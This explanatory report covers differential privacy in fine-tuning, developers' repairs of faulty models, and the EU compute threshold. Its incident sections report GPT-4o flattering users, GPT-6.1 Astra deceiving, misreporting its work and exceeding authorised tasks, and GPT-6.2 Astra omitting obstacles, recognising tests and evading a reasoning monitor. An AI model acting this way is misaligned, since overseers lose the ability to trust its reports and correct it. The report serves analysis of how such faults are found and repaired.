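A weaker attacker, with only the public base model for comparison, scored between 50% and 58% on average at an ε of 8. The remaining risk is greatest when someone outside the organisation has very similar data, as another hospital might.

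### Whose data does private fine-tuning protect?

Tramèr and colleagues object that fine-tuning with differential privacy doesn't protect the pretraining data. They describe a company that privately fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages and calls the result privacy-preserving. A user named Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. GPT-2 had memorised the number from a report he made to the government years earlier. The company is fictional, but Peter W. is a real person whose number GPT-2 did memorise.

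People whose information is on the web haven't necessarily agreed to its use in pretraining. GPT-2's training data included a chat log whose participants probably didn't know it was public. Tramèr and colleagues worry that calling models trained on such data private will make people distrust differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

Marek and colleagues' results support the objection. They counted the passages that Pythia had memorised from pretraining and could still reproduce after private fine-tuning on other data. With most methods, more than 460 remained. Prefix-tuning left the fewest, but about 430 remained even with an ε of 0.1.

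The objection matters less to an organisation that wants to protect only its own data. A hospital that downloads a model must keep its patients' data confidential, and private fine-tuning can help. The hospital didn't choose the pretraining data, and Peter W.'s number would be just as exposed if it didn't fine-tune the model. The hospital should still state which data the guarantee covers, and test whether the base model outputs personal details before letting the public use it.

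The developer of the base model can't use this defence, because it chose the pretraining data. It could use DP throughout training, as Google did, or train only on curated sources or on text whose owners have consented, which Tramèr and colleagues suggest exploring. Ordinary changes can also reduce memorisation, though without any guarantee, and newer Gemma models trained without DP memorise less than older ones. As the previous section showed, unlearning a particular record after training may hide it without removing it.

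Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the standard tests show how well private fine-tuning works on sensitive data. OpenAI's CLIP reaches 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on any of its images, so a private method that scores slightly higher has learned very little from them. Similarly, GPT-3 averaged 76.3% on Hanke and colleagues' tasks without seeing any private examples. Medical records may look much less like web data than these test sets do. Later research cited in an updated version of *Position* found that private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results. This is encouraging, but the research did not compare private fine-tuning with private training from scratch.

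### Private models learn fewer facts

An organisation may fine-tune a model to teach it a task or facts, and differential privacy makes facts much harder to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by using LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that didn't exist when GPT-J's pretraining data was collected.

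They then gave the model the titles of those 355 articles and had it write the text. A second model split the text into single claims and checked each against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the article supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
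| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the AI articles by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning kept less than a fifth of that gain with an ε of 16 and none of it with an ε of 8. On science, where GPT-J probably knew some of the material already, it kept about a third of the gain at either setting. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to what the model had learned in pretraining. So private fine-tuning mostly failed to teach the model new facts, and the model made something up instead.

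Five graduate students also checked claims from 30 of the AI articles, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with private fine-tuning at ε = 16. In the more accurate half, the article supported 54% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after private fine-tuning.

The effect was larger in pretraining. VaultGemma's claims were correct 43.2% of the time on AI and 39.5% on science, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. On science it did no better than the older GPT-2, which scored 39.1% even though it had never seen the articles. But VaultGemma is weaker than the other Gemma models at almost everything, so this comparison doesn't show that DP affects facts more than other abilities.

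Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also measured how often an invented fact must appear in the training data for GPT-2 to learn it. Without DP, one appearance per pass through the data was enough over 15 passes. With an ε of 30, it took 60 appearances per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, even 60 weren't enough. The facts made up only 580 examples per pass, and DP works much better with large datasets, so these thresholds probably don't apply to training runs like that of VaultGemma, which learned some facts with an ε of 2.

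A hospital could therefore use private fine-tuning to teach a model to sort referral letters or write in the format of a discharge summary, but it shouldn't expect the model to learn what is in the records. When a doctor asks about a patient, the hospital can put the relevant record in the prompt. Differential privacy doesn't limit what the answer then reveals about that patient, so the hospital has to control who can ask.

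## How do developers choose between a new prompt, more tuning and a new model?

Companies rarely explain why they chose one way of repairing a model over another. OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, explained some of their decisions after public failures in 2025 and 2026. None of the immediate repairs was a new pretraining run, although xAI's founder, Elon Musk, proposed one.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

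In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training, which used reinforcement learning with a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

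According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt change took effect about two days after the full release. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, compared the two prompts. The old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference, while the new one included an instruction to avoid flattery. Willison (2025) also quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the original system message had had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote".

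OpenAI later blamed the problem mostly on training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A prompt can't undo that, but it can make the resulting behaviour better or worse, so McLaughlin's explanation may also be partly right.

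OpenAI credits the new prompt with reducing much of the harm but has published no measurements. The rollback began within hours, so few people used the faulty model with the new prompt for long. The case is good evidence that developers can change a prompt quickly, but it reveals little about how much the change helped.

Besides prompting, fine-tuning and retraining, developers can restore a model's old weights, which requires no training. This only works if the older version is still available and doesn't have the same fault. It also loses the update's improvements, and the next round of post-training can bring the fault back.

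OpenAI therefore changed its training and testing too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the failure, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to revise its training techniques and system prompts to discourage sycophancy.

In the second post, OpenAI explains why it missed the problem. Its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but a small trial with users went well, and OpenAI decided to launch. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn better ratings would be expected to do well on it even if its answers had not improved.

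OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models before release. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if its metrics looked good. These changes take staff time and may delay releases, but they apply to every later update.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 in the morning, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes.

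The replies stopped within about a day. xAI then published Grok's system prompts, promised stricter review, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock. A harmful prompt edit reaches users as fast as a repair does, so a company that relies on prompts for safety needs to control who can change them.

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement on July 12, xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the bot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. xAI had removed some instructions to see which caused the behaviour, and identified several that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led the bot to copy extremist views from earlier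 posts in the same thread.

Comparing the same weights with and without a line of the prompt is a sound way to test whether that line caused a behavior. But xAI released no figures from its experiments, and it had an interest in blaming old code rather than the model it was selling. The company switched the bot off on X during the incident and removed the code.

That month, Musk wrote on X that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but that too much bad material was coming in through the foundation model. He said the next foundation model would be better because xAI was selecting its training data more carefully.

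The two explanations are compatible, since the instructions could have triggered something the model had learned in pretraining. But Musk's post makes a weak case for retraining. Several hours is a short trial, and he didn't mention trying further post-training, which costs far less than a new foundation model. He also gave no evidence that different pretraining data would solve the problem.

xAI went on using prompts in the meantime. Grok 4, released on July 9, had two new faults, which xAI described on July 15. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier incident and called itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt to address both. The first fault shows a limit of removing a bad instruction, because the web now contained the results of the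 old one and Grok could find them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release and had more time to choose. The model was an update to GPT-6 Astra, which works through long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed its instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

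On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and several outlets summarised the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

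Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports one improvement, that the model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got hard. Jain said safety and alignment involve a trade-off. Training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks may also teach it not to stop and ask for permission, though OpenAI hasn't published its rewards.

If that is the cause, the obvious remedy is to change the rewards and repeat the reinforcement learning. OpenAI seems to have chosen this remedy. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company planned to keep the "base architecture" and run more reinforcement learning on it for later GPT-6 models. Strictly, an architecture is a network's design, but reinforcement learning needs trained weights, so the phrase probably means OpenAI kept the pretrained model. The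 other two summaries don't mention this plan.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the Journal's report. A pretraining run the size of Grok 4's would take almost five months on 100,000 H100s, so OpenAI is unlikely to have pretrained a replacement from scratch in that time. It also paused training for its most capable systems during this period. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

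The repair may have taken longer than seven weeks. OpenAI had restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra on August 28, a month before the cancellation became public. If GPT-6.2 came from that run, some of the work was already under way by then.

The new version was only a partial success. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* report similar results on most alignment tests, especially those involving long tasks, but the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly for inaccurate reporting, yet the model it released was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at a related task. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell how much the extra training helped.

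The card also reports that resistance to jailbreaks declined during development, and that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. At the least, the similar scores are less reassuring, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

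Neither OpenAI nor xAI has disclosed what any of these repairs cost or which alternatives it rejected, so it isn't known whether OpenAI tried a new prompt or a short round of fine-tuning on GPT-6.1 before cancelling it. A company may also choose a repair because its engineers are free that week or because a competitor has just released a model. These cases show what large developers do under pressure, but not that another route would have worked less well or cost more.

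### Choices for customers and users of open weights

A ChatGPT user who disliked the sycophantic GPT-4o could write custom instructions asking it to be more critical, but could not restore the earlier weights or change the reward that had caused the problem. A business that uses a closed model through an API is in much the same position once it loses access to fine-tuning, though it can switch to another model.

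Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep an older version for as long as they like, fine-tune it, and compare the two. But they usually don't have the model's pretraining data or the kind of post-training material OpenAI used for each GPT-4o update, such as user ratings, reward signals and the weight given to each signal. So they can train the finished model further but can't repeat its post-training with one reward removed.

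OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone within a day because it ran the model on its own computers. The developer of an open model can release corrected weights, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It therefore has more reason to find such faults before release.

### The European compute threshold

An organisation that can afford to retrain someone else's model may take on legal duties by doing so. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider too. The change has to affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly, and the indicator for this is compute:

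$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac13\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model classed as posing systemic risk. Those amounts would cost about $78,000 and $7.8 million on H100s, at the useful rate and median price in the earlier examples.

The table applies the usual limit to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and cost about $21 million to train on 15.1 trillion tokens. It assumes that every change updates all the weights.

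| Change to the model | Training tokens | Share of original compute | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning run | 64 million | 0.0004% | $90 |
| Late documents about well-behaved AI | 1 billion | 0.007% | $1,400 |
| Repeated midtraining | 1.9 trillion | 13% | $2.7 million |
| The EU limit | 5.0 trillion | 33% | $7.1 million |

Almost every repair that an outside organisation could afford falls far below the limit. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach it. UNDO, which damages an unlearned model and repairs it by distillation, might reach it, because its strongest setting took 60–80% as many training steps as retraining. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, including any new training data. This paperwork would cost little compared with $7 million of computing.

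The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The duties for providers of new models began on August 2, 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from a year later.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples takes almost no compute but can undo a model's safety training. A company that did this to an open model would normally stay below the limit, while one that spent $8 million removing dangerous knowledge from the model in the table would exceed it.
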